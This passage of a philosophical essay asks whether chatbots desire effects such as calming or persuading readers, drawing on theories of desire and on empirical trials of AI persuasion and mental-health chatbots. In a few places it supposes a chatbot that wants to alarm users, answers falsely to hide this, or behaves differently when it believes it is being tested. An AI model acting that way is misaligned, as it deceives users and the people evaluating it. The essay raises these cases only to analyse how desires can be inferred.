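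A sceptic would also be arguing in a circle to say that chatbots want nothing because they perform no perlocutionary acts, if the only reason for denying the acts is that chatbots want nothing. Frankish avoids this by arguing against the desires first, from needs and prediction, and only then denying the acts.

Observers can avoid assuming that the chatbot has desires by starting with the effect. They can establish that the reply made the woman calmer without any view about what the chatbot wanted, just as a doctor can establish that a tablet lowered someone's blood pressure. They can then ask whether the chatbot is disposed to behave in ways that tend to have this effect, and whether a desire is the best explanation of that disposition.

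If an effect doesn't need a speaker who intended it, the effect alone is very weak evidence of desire. A tablet can reliably lower blood pressure without wanting anything. On the narrow reading, which requires intention, one confirmed perlocutionary act would have proved the desire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot that wanted its readers calm would calm 80 anxious people in 100, and one that merely wrote gentle text would calm 75. An observer who thought the two equally likely, and then learned that the woman had grown calmer, should multiply the odds that the chatbot wanted her calm by 80/75, or about 1.07. The observer's confidence would rise from 50 to about 52 per cent.

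Someone who begins from effects also has to avoid some common verbs. "The chatbot persuaded her" and "the chatbot comforted her" suggest a purpose to most readers, even if Austin would have allowed them without one. Writing that the woman changed her mind because she read the reply is clumsier, but it is worth doing because the easier wording would assume that the chatbot had a purpose. An effect also cannot show by itself whether a chatbot manipulated someone or merely happened to mislead her, which is often what people most want to know.

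### Doubts about whether chatbots speak at all

Other philosophers deny that chatbots perform speech acts, and some deny that their sentences mean anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) argues that nobody should simply dismiss the idea that chatbots can make assertions, but also that the objections to it are weighty.

One objection is that chatbots cannot form intentions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) are its best-known defenders, though they also consider whether a chatbot might make assertions on behalf of a human, as a spokesman does. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that treating chatbots as proxies can explain who is responsible for what they say. He thinks responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself, so we must either conclude that it doesn't speak or broaden our notion of responsibility. None of this affects the woman's calm. If the chatbot cannot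 form intentions at all, that would be evidence against its desiring her calm only if wanting something required the ability to intend it, and the simple dispositional formula doesn't require that.

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, takes no position on whether chatbots can form intentions. He argues instead that they cannot have intentions, or other mental states, that are *about* anybody's mental states. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if one intervened. In church records from Murcia, in Spain, rain was more likely on a given day if the local church had prayed for it during the previous month. The likely explanation is that droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, the records support

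P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

but they do not establish

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where "do" marks an intervention, such as deciding to pray tonight.

On Pearl's view, a system that learns only from correlations cannot reach causal conclusions unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and standard language models start with none. Tiehen adds that understanding beliefs and feelings means having a causal theory of them, which includes, for example, the idea that fear makes people flee. A model without causal understanding therefore has no concept of belief. Since asserting something involves intending to cause a belief in someone, the model cannot assert anything. By the same reasoning, it might learn that gentle words and calm people often appear together in text without understanding that writing gentle words would calm someone.

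This argument casts doubt on the chatbot's desire, but not on the effect of its reply. If a chatbot cannot have mental states about mental states, it cannot want the woman to be calm, or want her to believe that one poor night rarely spoils an interview.

Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial and that language models do fairly well on standard tests of understanding other minds, which he attributes to a mechanism unlike the human one. Training on human feedback raises a further difficulty, because the model produces replies and the ratings depend on them. That looks more like intervening than like reading old church records. At most, the model would learn what affects raters, but that would still be learning what affects some human minds.

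Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the most sweeping denial in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, where they argue that the outputs mean nothing because language models lack the required intentions. They start from ambiguous sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window," which could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what the speaker intended. They extend the point to all language, since any string of marks could have meant something else. One of their reasons for denying that models have such intentions is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning applies. This reason is weaker than it looks, because only the initial numbers are the same, and the model then adjusts them to fit the surrounding words.

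Green argues in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that chatbots perform at least what Austin called phatic acts, and that their words have their ordinary meaning even if nobody means anything by them. A phatic act is producing words as words of a language and in keeping with its grammar. Someone who reads a Latin sentence aloud without understanding it performs one, and the words keep their usual meaning. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of a sentence would not contain words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell, whereas grammar does influence what a language model writes. Green leaves open whether chatbots also perform illocutionary acts.

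The list of effects stays much the same whoever is right in this dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs they call meaningless. So even if the reply was meaningless, as they claim, the woman could have learned something from it about sleep and interviews, and felt better as a result.

Their view would change only how we describe the source of some effects. In the list, we attributed her putting away her notes to the force of the reply, meaning the fact that it was advice. If the chatbot gave no advice, she put them away because she took the sentence as advice, and the line for uptake should record what she took the reply to be.

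## State what the theory of desire requires, and fix the beliefs

Suppose we know that the woman grew calmer because she read the reply. On the dispositional theory, her calm is evidence about what the chatbot wanted only if sending the reply was an action of the chatbot's, based on its beliefs about her. Some people doubt that a program that only writes text can act at all. And if we can attribute any beliefs we like to the chatbot, the same reply will fit opposite desires.

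### Whether writing a reply is acting

A language model seems able to take very few actions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat this as a problem about affordances, the actions available to an agent. A bare model has no body and produces only text, which looks like a poor basis for carrying out complicated plans.

The first of their two replies is that the problem disappears once somebody connects the model to a machine. Google's PaLM-E joined a language model to a robotic limb that can sort through the objects on a counter and pick up a bag of potato chips when a user asks for it. This answers anyone who thinks that language models are by nature unable to act, but it is a weaker reply in the case of the chatbot on the woman's phone, which had no limb.

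The other reply is that text alone allows a rich enough range of actions. Much of what people do now takes place in text, and Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a person who acted only through text should lack beliefs and desires. Someone who can move only enough to type can still turn down a job or comfort her brother. This shows that being limited to text doesn't prevent someone from acting, but not that whatever produces text is acting, because the person we imagine already had desires.

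Goldstein and Levinstein first look to games for evidence about actual models. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. In a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it tended to ask for less as responder after a turn as proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents. I would not put much weight on this evidence without knowing why the models' choices changed, since the text of an earlier round could alter a later choice without any planning by the model.

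Coding agents are better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. But a user sets the goal, so Goldstein and Levinstein call the desires we ascribe to them "parasitic on explicit instructions". An instruction need not rule out a desire. A nurse may come to want her patients calm because her manager told her to keep them calm. But her behaviour could also be explained by a desire only to do as she is told.

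Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, count verbal behaviour as action from the start. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants are programs built around a language model. Each observes and acts in the town through descriptions in ordinary language. One inhabitant had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little would connect these conversations without the goal. This is an easy case because programmers had written the goal into the inhabitant's description and built the software to consult it, whereas an ordinary chatbot's desires, if it has any, are not written down like this.

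Producing text can be acting, but a sleeper who mumbles a promise produces words without acting. On a dispositional theory, the difference depends on how the words vary with what the speaker believes.

### Wanting another person to feel something

A person can desire that someone else be in a certain state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants Janet to love him. John wants this if he is disposed to take whatever actions he believes are likely to make her love him. He may write to her or learn to cook, but these actions are distinct from the outcome he wants, which depends on Janet.

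The condition requires John to have beliefs about what would win Janet's love and to be disposed to act on them. He doesn't have to be good at winning it or know what she is thinking. The condition stays the same if we replace John with a chatbot and Janet's love with the woman's calm. If John would settle for having Janet *say* that she loves him, he would be disposed to do rather different things.

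Some apparent desires are for things that no action could bring about. The encyclopedia mentions wanting pi to be a rational number and wanting never to have been born. Defenders of the action-based theory may call these wishes rather than desires. A chatbot's replies could hardly reveal a wish of this kind, such as a wish that the woman had slept well last week.

### Three versions of the theory

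Stalnaker repairs the simple formula by making desire depend on what an agent's actions would tend to bring about if its beliefs, "whatever they are", were true. Michael Smith has another belief-relative version of the theory, on which to desire *p* is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about *p*.

A chatbot can have a tic like the stutter that refuted the simple formula. Suppose it ends every reply with a question, such as whether the reader would like some interview tips. Tired people answer, get another question and stay up later than they meant to. The chatbot is disposed to act in ways that keep them awake, so the simple formula implies that it wants them awake.

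Smith's version avoids this. If the chatbot has no belief about what its questions do to people's sleep, the habit is no evidence that it wants them awake. Even if it has the belief, it must also be disposed to use other means to keep them awake to count as wanting this. When a reader writes that she is turning off her phone, a chatbot that wanted her awake would be inclined to mention something that might keep her in the conversation, such as a worrying detail about the interview.

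On a quick reading, Stalnaker's version still counts the woman who stutters as wanting to, because she would stutter in a world where all her beliefs were true. We can avoid this result by reading "whatever they are" as covering different sets of beliefs. An agent that desires *p* will behave differently if its beliefs about how to get *p* are different. If the woman came to believe that whispering made people stutter, she would not start whispering for that reason. Similarly, a chatbot with a mere habit of asking questions would keep asking them after it learned that questions send people to sleep.

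The two belief-relative versions also differ over how much an agent must believe. Suppose a chatbot believes that the woman is afraid of oversleeping, and tells her to set two alarms. If that belief is true, the advice would tend to calm her. For Stalnaker, this can count towards a desire that she be calm, even if the chatbot has no belief about what calms people. Smith's version requires the chatbot to believe that the advice is likely to calm her. If Tiehen is right that language models have no causal understanding of minds, the chatbot could not meet Smith's condition. It might still have the pattern of dispositions that Stalnaker describes, although Tiehen would deny that any of its states were about her feelings.

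Lewis (2009), in *Desire as belief*, defends a thesis about motivation that fits either version. He holds that we are disposed to do what will serve our desires according to our beliefs, and that without desires nothing would move us to do one thing rather than another. A chatbot gives some replies more readily than others. If its replies are actions, Lewis's thesis implies that it desires something, though perhaps only to play Frankish's chat game.

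Some philosophers think that judging an action to be good can move a person who has no desire to do it. By analogy, a chatbot might comfort people because it takes comforting them to be right, without wanting anyone to be calm. Smith argued that no state could be both a belief and a desire. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on his work express doubt that such a state would be incoherent, but say he can still argue that it would not help to explain anything. That argument may not settle the matter for people, who can tell us that they acted from duty. For a chatbot, it is reasonable to let "desire" cover whatever plays the motivating role in producing its replies, though the word then implies less than it does in ordinary life.

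### The nervous tennis player

Dennis Stampe's tennis player is a problem for the belief-relative versions too. The player believes that if he serves in a certain way he will double fault, which loses him the point. This belief makes him nervous, and his nervousness disposes him to serve that way. So he is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, even though he doesn't want one.

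A chatbot could be in a similar position. Suppose a company's instructions include the sentence "Mentioning the clock makes people with insomnia anxious." The chatbot believes this. But the sentence also puts the word "clock" into the text the model is continuing, which makes the word more likely to appear in the reply. The chatbot tells the woman not to look at the clock, and she looks at it. Its belief led it to mention the clock, but it was not trying to make her anxious.

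Smith's phrase "whatever actions" resolves much of this. The player is disposed to serve in one unfortunate way, but not to walk up to the line and hit two balls gently into the net, although he knows that this would produce a double fault with much less effort. Similarly, the chatbot doesn't go on to list the questions that interviewers use to catch people out.

That may not cover every case. A player might be so anxious that any thought about how to double fault makes him do it. If his beliefs about how to double fault changed, his serve would change with them, but he still would not want to lose the point. The reason seems to be that he doesn't choose the serve as a means to anything.

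According to the standard story of action in *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), an agent's beliefs should answer to its total evidence, and its desires for means should cohere with its desires for ends. A tennis player who double-faults because she believes she will has only the end of winning the point, and her serve doesn't advance that end. Other philosophers avoid counting her belief as a desire by defining a desire by its function, since causing double faults is not the function of a belief about them.

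Researchers could compare the chatbot's replies before and after changing the instruction to read "Mentioning the clock makes people with insomnia relax." If the chatbot still mentions the clock just as often, it is probably repeating a word it was given. If it mentions the clock only when it believes that doing so alarms people, it looks much more like a system that wants to alarm them.

### Replies that misfire

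Stalnaker's clause about true beliefs explains how a reply can manifest a desire to calm the woman and still alarm her. Suppose that paying attention to her breathing gives her panic attacks, and that she hasn't mentioned this. The chatbot takes her to be an ordinary nervous person and suggests breathing slowly, and she panics. The suggestion would still have tended to calm her in a world where the chatbot's beliefs were true.

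A reply can also calm the woman by luck. Suppose a chatbot wants to frighten her and writes three paragraphs about what lack of sleep does to memory. She is a sleep scientist, so she notices that the findings concern weeks of broken sleep rather than one bad night, and she relaxes. The reply calmed her, but it doesn't manifest a desire for her calm, because it would have alarmed the reader the chatbot had in mind.

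A chatbot's success rate is a better guide to its desires when the chatbot is well informed. Two chatbots might want equally strongly to calm their readers but get very different results because one knows more about its readers, so neither result would show how strong the desire was.

The clause also matters if the chatbot believes the woman's message is a test that engineers wrote to see how it would respond. If that belief were true, there would be no anxious woman, and a soothing reply would not tend to calm anyone. The reply might show that the chatbot wants to do well on tests, but it would be poor evidence of a desire about her, even though she is real and now feels better.

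It also matters how the chatbot identifies her. Stanley explains in *“Assertion” and Intentionality* that, for Stalnaker, the content of a belief or desire depends only on which possibilities it distinguishes. If the woman is user 4417 in the company's records, there is no possible situation in which she is calm and user 4417 is not. Wanting the woman to be calm and wanting user 4417 to be calm would then be the same desire. But a chatbot that has not identified her as user 4417 might comfort her in conversation and ignore a note saying that user 4417 is distressed. Stanley thinks cases of this kind are a serious problem for the view. An observer can avoid the problem in practice by recording how the chatbot identifies the woman as well as what it believes about her.

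However cruel a reply is, someone can excuse it as a misfire by inventing a belief that, if true, would have made the reply kind. To say that a reply misfired, one needs some reason to think that the chatbot had the mistaken belief.

### One reply, two opposite desires

We can infer an agent's desires from its behaviour only if we know its beliefs, and we can infer its beliefs only if we know its desires. This is the holism problem, and a small example with invented numbers shows how serious it can be.

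Suppose a chatbot can send the woman reply A or reply B, and she will end up either calm or alarmed. One system wants her calm and believes A would calm her with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3. Another wants her alarmed and believes A would *alarm* her with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3.

| What the system wants | Believed chance that A calms her | Believed chance that B calms her | Believed chance that A gets what it wants | Believed chance that B gets what it wants | Reply sent |
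|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her calm | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
| Her alarm | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |

Both systems send A. We can see why by writing the value that a system gives to a reply *r* as

V(*r*) = P(calm | *r*) × *u*(calm) + P(alarm | *r*) × *u*(alarm)

where P is the probability that the system believes in and *u* is how much it wants each result. If we swap the two probabilities and also swap the two values of *u*, the sum stays the same. The two systems would therefore agree about reply C, reply D and any other reply, provided that their beliefs were reversed in every case. Watching them choose replies for a year would not tell us which was which.

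Systems can also make the same choice when their desires differ in strength. Suppose a chatbot could look up the time of the first train before answering, and the delay has a disutility of 0.1. One system wants the woman calm with strength 1 and believes looking it up would raise the chance of calm by 0.2. Another wants her calm with strength 4 and believes it would raise the chance by 0.05. For both, strength times the increase in probability is 0.2, which is more than 0.1, so both look up the train. If we knew what each system believed, we could vary the delay and infer the strength of its desire from the longest delay it would accept.

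### How evidence about beliefs breaks the tie

Suppose an observer initially thinks the system is equally likely to desire calm or alarm, and equally likely to have the beliefs in the first row or the reversed beliefs in the second. The system then sends A. A desire for calm with the first set of beliefs would fit this, and so would a desire for alarm with the second. Each combination had an initial probability of 0.25, so the observer has learned nothing about which desire the system has.

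Suppose that separate evidence makes the observer 95 per cent sure of the first set of beliefs. The combination with a desire for calm then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, and the one with a desire for alarm has 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. After seeing the system send A, the observer should be 95 per cent sure that it wants her calm, which is exactly how sure the observer was of the first set of beliefs.

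Several choices can give stronger evidence of a desire than one, but only if the system's possible mistakes about its readers are independent. Suppose facts calm one reader, jokes calm another, and a third likes to be told to ring her sister, and the system sends each the reply that suits her. If the observer is 95 per cent sure that the system is right about each reader, and a mistake about one would not make a mistake about another more likely, each reply gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a desire for calm, and the three together give 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1. A system that wanted all three readers alarmed would send these replies only if it were wrong about all three for unrelated reasons.

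If a single error could reverse all three beliefs at once, the odds remain 19 to 1. A chatbot that mistook every sign of calm for alarm would make the same error with a thousand readers as with one. Varied readers, whose reactions the chatbot would have to learn about in different ways, are therefore more useful than many conversations.

A better way to tell the two systems apart is to change their beliefs. Suppose researchers give both systems a record of 200 earlier readers. Of the 100 who received A, 80 grew calmer, and of the 100 who received B, only 30 did. The system that wants calm should keep sending A, while the one that wants alarm should switch to B if it takes in the record.

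### Finding out what a chatbot believes

We could ask the chatbot which reply is more likely to calm an anxious reader. Its answer is some evidence of what it believes, but answering is also an action. A system that wanted to alarm people might also want to hide this, and could answer falsely. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that a model's answers might sometimes differ from each other because what it says differs from what it believes. So taking the answer at face value assumes something about the chatbot's desires, which we were trying to discover.

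It helps to check whether the same belief explains behaviour in unrelated tasks. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents a way to test whether a single hidden belief state underlies a model's different outputs. The inferred state must have simple relations to several kinds of behaviour, meet the requirements of decision theory, and predict behaviour in subjects or framings of a decision that were not used to infer it. The paper concludes that ideas like belief can help explain how models make decisions, but it leaves open what would ultimately justify using the word.

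One might test the woman's chatbot by asking it to choose a leaflet for a sleep clinic, mark a trainee's attempt at comforting a patient, and write a scene in which a friend says the wrong thing. If all three results fit the belief that a gentle reply calms people, it is reasonable to assume that belief when interpreting what the chatbot wrote to her. A system that believed gentle replies alarm people, and whose only desire was to alarm, would have to get all three tasks wrong or have some further reason for getting them right.

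Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an early example. A group trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

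A good probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, because the probe might be computing the board from a record of the moves. To test this, researchers edit the internal activity, for instance so that a black square registers as white, and check whether the model's next move changes to match. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model relies on that activity to keep track of the board.

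The same method could in principle separate the two systems in the table. Suppose researchers found the internal activity that carries a model's estimate of how likely reply A is to calm this reader, and lowered the estimate. A system that wanted her calm would become less inclined to send A, and one that wanted her alarmed would become more inclined to. Beliefs about a stranger's feelings are probably much harder to find than beliefs about the state of a square. Goldstein and Levinstein also report a dispute over whether models have any internal marker for truth and falsity, and think the evidence that models have beliefs in this stricter sense is inconclusive.

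Finding such activity doesn't show what it represents, or whether it is a belief or a desire. Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires by how they respond to contrary evidence. A belief that the woman is calm tends to disappear when there is evidence that she isn't, while a desire that she be calm tends to survive that evidence and disposes the agent to calm her.

Stalnaker's theory also has a backward-looking aspect, which concerns what causes a belief and helps to settle what the belief is about. Stanley calls the formulas for belief and desire the forward-looking aspect, because they concern what an agent will do. A tree's rings indicate its age because, under good conditions, a tree has a given number of rings only if it has lived that many years. Similarly, on Stalnaker's view, an agent believes *p* when it is in a state that, under optimal conditions, it would be in only if *p* were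 true, and because *p* (or something that entails *p*) was true.

This makes a complete reversal of beliefs hard to defend. If a chatbot's internal state regularly arises because readers have become calm, then by this standard it represents their calm, and it cannot be a belief that they are alarmed. The chatbot can still be wrong about particular readers, or about kinds of readers it has seldom encountered. It also doesn't matter that the state consists of long lists of numbers, because on Stalnaker's view, two agents can share a belief while representing it in radically different forms.

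The optimal conditions are hard to specify. Stanley quotes Barry Loewer's requirement that a full reduction of belief specify them without mentioning beliefs or meanings. For a chatbot, they would presumably include readers who report their feelings sincerely, and sincerity depends on what the readers believe. That is a problem for explaining all belief in physical terms, but less of a problem for someone who already accepts that people have beliefs and wants to know only whether a chatbot does.

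### Beliefs and desires as a package

Many philosophers would say that the holism problem is no reason for scepticism, because it applies to people as well. Stalnaker calls belief and desire "correlative dispositional states", and his definition of each mentions the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a dispositionalist has to check whether an agent's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Davidson similarly held that someone interpreting a stranger's language from scratch must work out what the stranger believes and what the words mean at the same time.

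On this defence, we should ascribe whichever package of beliefs and desires best explains everything the agent does and would do, so we don't have to discover the beliefs first. If a man takes an umbrella, we assume that he thinks it may rain and wants to stay dry. We could instead suppose that he wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas attract water, but to explain the rest of his behaviour we would soon have to ascribe odd beliefs to him about raincoats, bus shelters and roofs.

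This is enough when the observations are varied and the rival packages require many unlikely beliefs. It is also easier to defend when the agent has had good opportunities to learn. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has processed many descriptions of people comforting each other, so it would be surprising if it believed that kind words generally cause panic. Dennett's advice to credit a system with the beliefs it ought to have, given its history, supports the same conclusion.

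The defence is not enough when we have only one conversation, or many of the same kind, because several packages of beliefs and desires will then fit, and choosing the kindest would be a matter of taste. It is also not enough when it matters what the system would do after its beliefs changed. A chatbot that wants people to be alarmed, but is mistaken about how to alarm them, may behave pleasantly until somebody corrects the mistake. It is also possible that no package fits well. Goldstein and Levinstein warn that an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork from its training and its various instructions, and that small changes of wording can change its behaviour. This also affects whose desire any package would describe.

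In the woman's conversation, the beliefs to fix are fairly modest. Nothing in her message suggested that she was joking or that breathing exercises upset her. A chatbot that took her at her word would believe that she was awake, worried and likely to respond as most worried people do. To learn what it was aiming at, one should look mainly at how such replies affect readers who fit that description. If a reader panics for a reason she didn't mention, her panic counts as harm done by the reply, but it is very weak evidence of what the chatbot wanted.

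## Measure how reliably replies persuade, reassure and prompt action

Suppose that 80 out of 100 anxious people feel calmer an hour after reading a chatbot's reply. This doesn't show that such replies tend to calm people, because worry often fades by itself. If 78 of the 80 would have felt calmer anyway, the replies calmed only two people.

A claim about what replies tend to bring about compares two probabilities. In Pearl's notation, the tendency is

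P(calm | do(reply)) − P(calm | do(alternative))

Measuring a reply's effect means comparing it with an alternative, which may be no reply or a different one. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, because each person either reads the reply or does not. Researchers therefore assign people to groups at random. This makes the groups roughly alike, so the results for people who got the alternative show what would probably have happened to the others if they had got it too.

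### Choosing the comparison

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety while they used a chatbot built for mental health. Within ten weeks, depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, both large changes. But the study had no comparison group without the chatbot. People tend to join such studies when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better ten weeks later anyway. Participants who used the chatbot more also improved more, but people who are recovering may have more energy to talk to it.

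Even with a comparison group, the result depends on what that group did. If its members were on a waiting list, the difference between the groups includes everything that came with the chatbot, such as the expectation of help and the relief of writing down one's troubles. If they chatted with a similar system about recycling, the difference excludes the effect of chatting itself. For studying desire, the most useful comparison is with other replies the chatbot could have sent, since a desire is supposed to explain why it sent this one. Few experiments make that comparison directly.

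### Persuasion

The evidence is strongest for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect was the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

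A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.76 points, and an earlier version by 8.62. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading one of its 200-word messages, which implies an effect of about seven points for the message. The seven-point figure is probably the better guide to the woman's case, because she read one short reply. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

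Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text without being told whether their partner was a person. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics, so the comparison accounted for the effect of a friendly chat with a machine.

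| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | Further effect of AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The models seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so the replies tended to produce agreement whether or not they informed the reader.

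Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of these participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Whether this fading matters depends on how long the effect needed to last. A chatbot that wanted to change a voter's mind for good would mostly have failed, but one that wanted the woman to believe she would be fine tomorrow needed the belief to last only until the interview.

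### Reassurance

Trials of reassurance are much smaller, and most measure symptoms over weeks. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, or a waiting list. All three kinds of symptom improved more in the chatbot group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

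Reports of this trial often give more striking numbers. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) lists average reductions among Therabot users of 51 per cent in depressive symptoms, 31 per cent in anxiety and 19 per cent in concerns related to eating disorders. If anxiety among people on the waiting list had fallen by, say, 12 per cent over the same weeks, Therabot would have accounted for 19 percentage points of the reduction in anxiety rather than all 31.

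Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used a better design for this purpose. They divided 185 adults between a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, ordinary ChatGPT, and a control group that only completed the assessments. Both chatbots reduced depression scores compared with the control group, with no significant difference between the two. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, which was the woman's problem.

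Other results for anxiety are mixed too. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies, mostly of older systems. Depression fell in the short term in all of them, but only some found any improvement in anxiety. In the first trial, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks were about 0.44 standard deviations less depressed afterward than students who received only information, but no less anxious.

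ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a more favourable result from a 12-week trial in distressed university students. Those who used a conversational AI ended up with lower anxiety scores than those in face-to-face group therapy. This is impressive if the group therapy worked, but if being in a group of strangers made some students more anxious, the chatbot users could have had lower scores without the chatbot calming anyone.

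Stress is closer to the woman's state than a clinical disorder is. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pools six studies of stress in adolescents and young adults. Chatbot users' stress fell by 0.41 standard deviations more than stress in the comparison groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user would show a bigger fall than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if chatbots had no effect.

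These trials provide little evidence about which features of a reply calm people. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, divided 60 Afghan women between GPT-4, the same model with instructions to be an empathetic listener, and a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell more in conversations where the chatbot's language more closely matched the woman's. But the researchers did not assign the degree of matching at random, so women who were already feeling better may have written in a way that was easier to match.

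A direct test of the reply about the interview would randomly assign people who cannot sleep before an important day to see either the chatbot's usual reply or an equally accurate but brusque one. The researchers could ask how worried people were ten minutes later and record their sleep with a wrist monitor. If the usual reply calmed 80 people in 100 and the brusque one 75, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 60 or even 200 participants would probably miss it.

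### Action

Self-reports are a poor measure of action. *Tailored to you* describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

Some of them may have planned to do it anyway, and others may have wanted to seem cooperative. People also do not take such advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) also cites an experiment in which they seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

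Recorded behaviour is better evidence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant submitted a form on a separate website with a name and email address. In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, those urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than those who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, with 9,950 people, the difference was 19.7 points.

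The first experiment also included a dull task where each click raised three pence for the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversation added only 2.3 clicks out of a possible 100, and that effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded a petition about child poverty.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, a rough calculation suggests the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, but the second experiment gave similar evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions and the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods.

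This supports listing the woman's beliefs and actions separately. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition. The woman probably already agreed that she should be in bed, so she may have been like the people most easily moved to act by such conversations.

### From pennies to a difference between groups

The donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows how to infer a tendency from raw behaviour. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity, and a control group had a non-political conversation with an AI.

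The raw outcome is the number of pence each person gave, from 0 to 100. Each group's figure is the average across everyone in it, including those who gave nothing. In the table below, the group sizes and the differences from control come from the experiment. The other figures are invented starting levels that fit the reported differences.

| Group | People | Share who gave | Average gift among givers | Average per person | Difference from control |
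|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 341 | | | 41.4p | |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 80% | 60.0p | 48.0p | +6.6p |
| AI | 1,528 | 86% | 72.9p | 62.7p | +21.3p |

For the AI group, 0.86 × 72.9 gives 62.7 pence per person. Someone who counted successes would report that 86 per cent of people donated after talking to the AI. But people in the control group gave 41.4 pence without any appeal, so on these figures about two thirds of the AI group's money would have come in anyway. Subtracting it leaves

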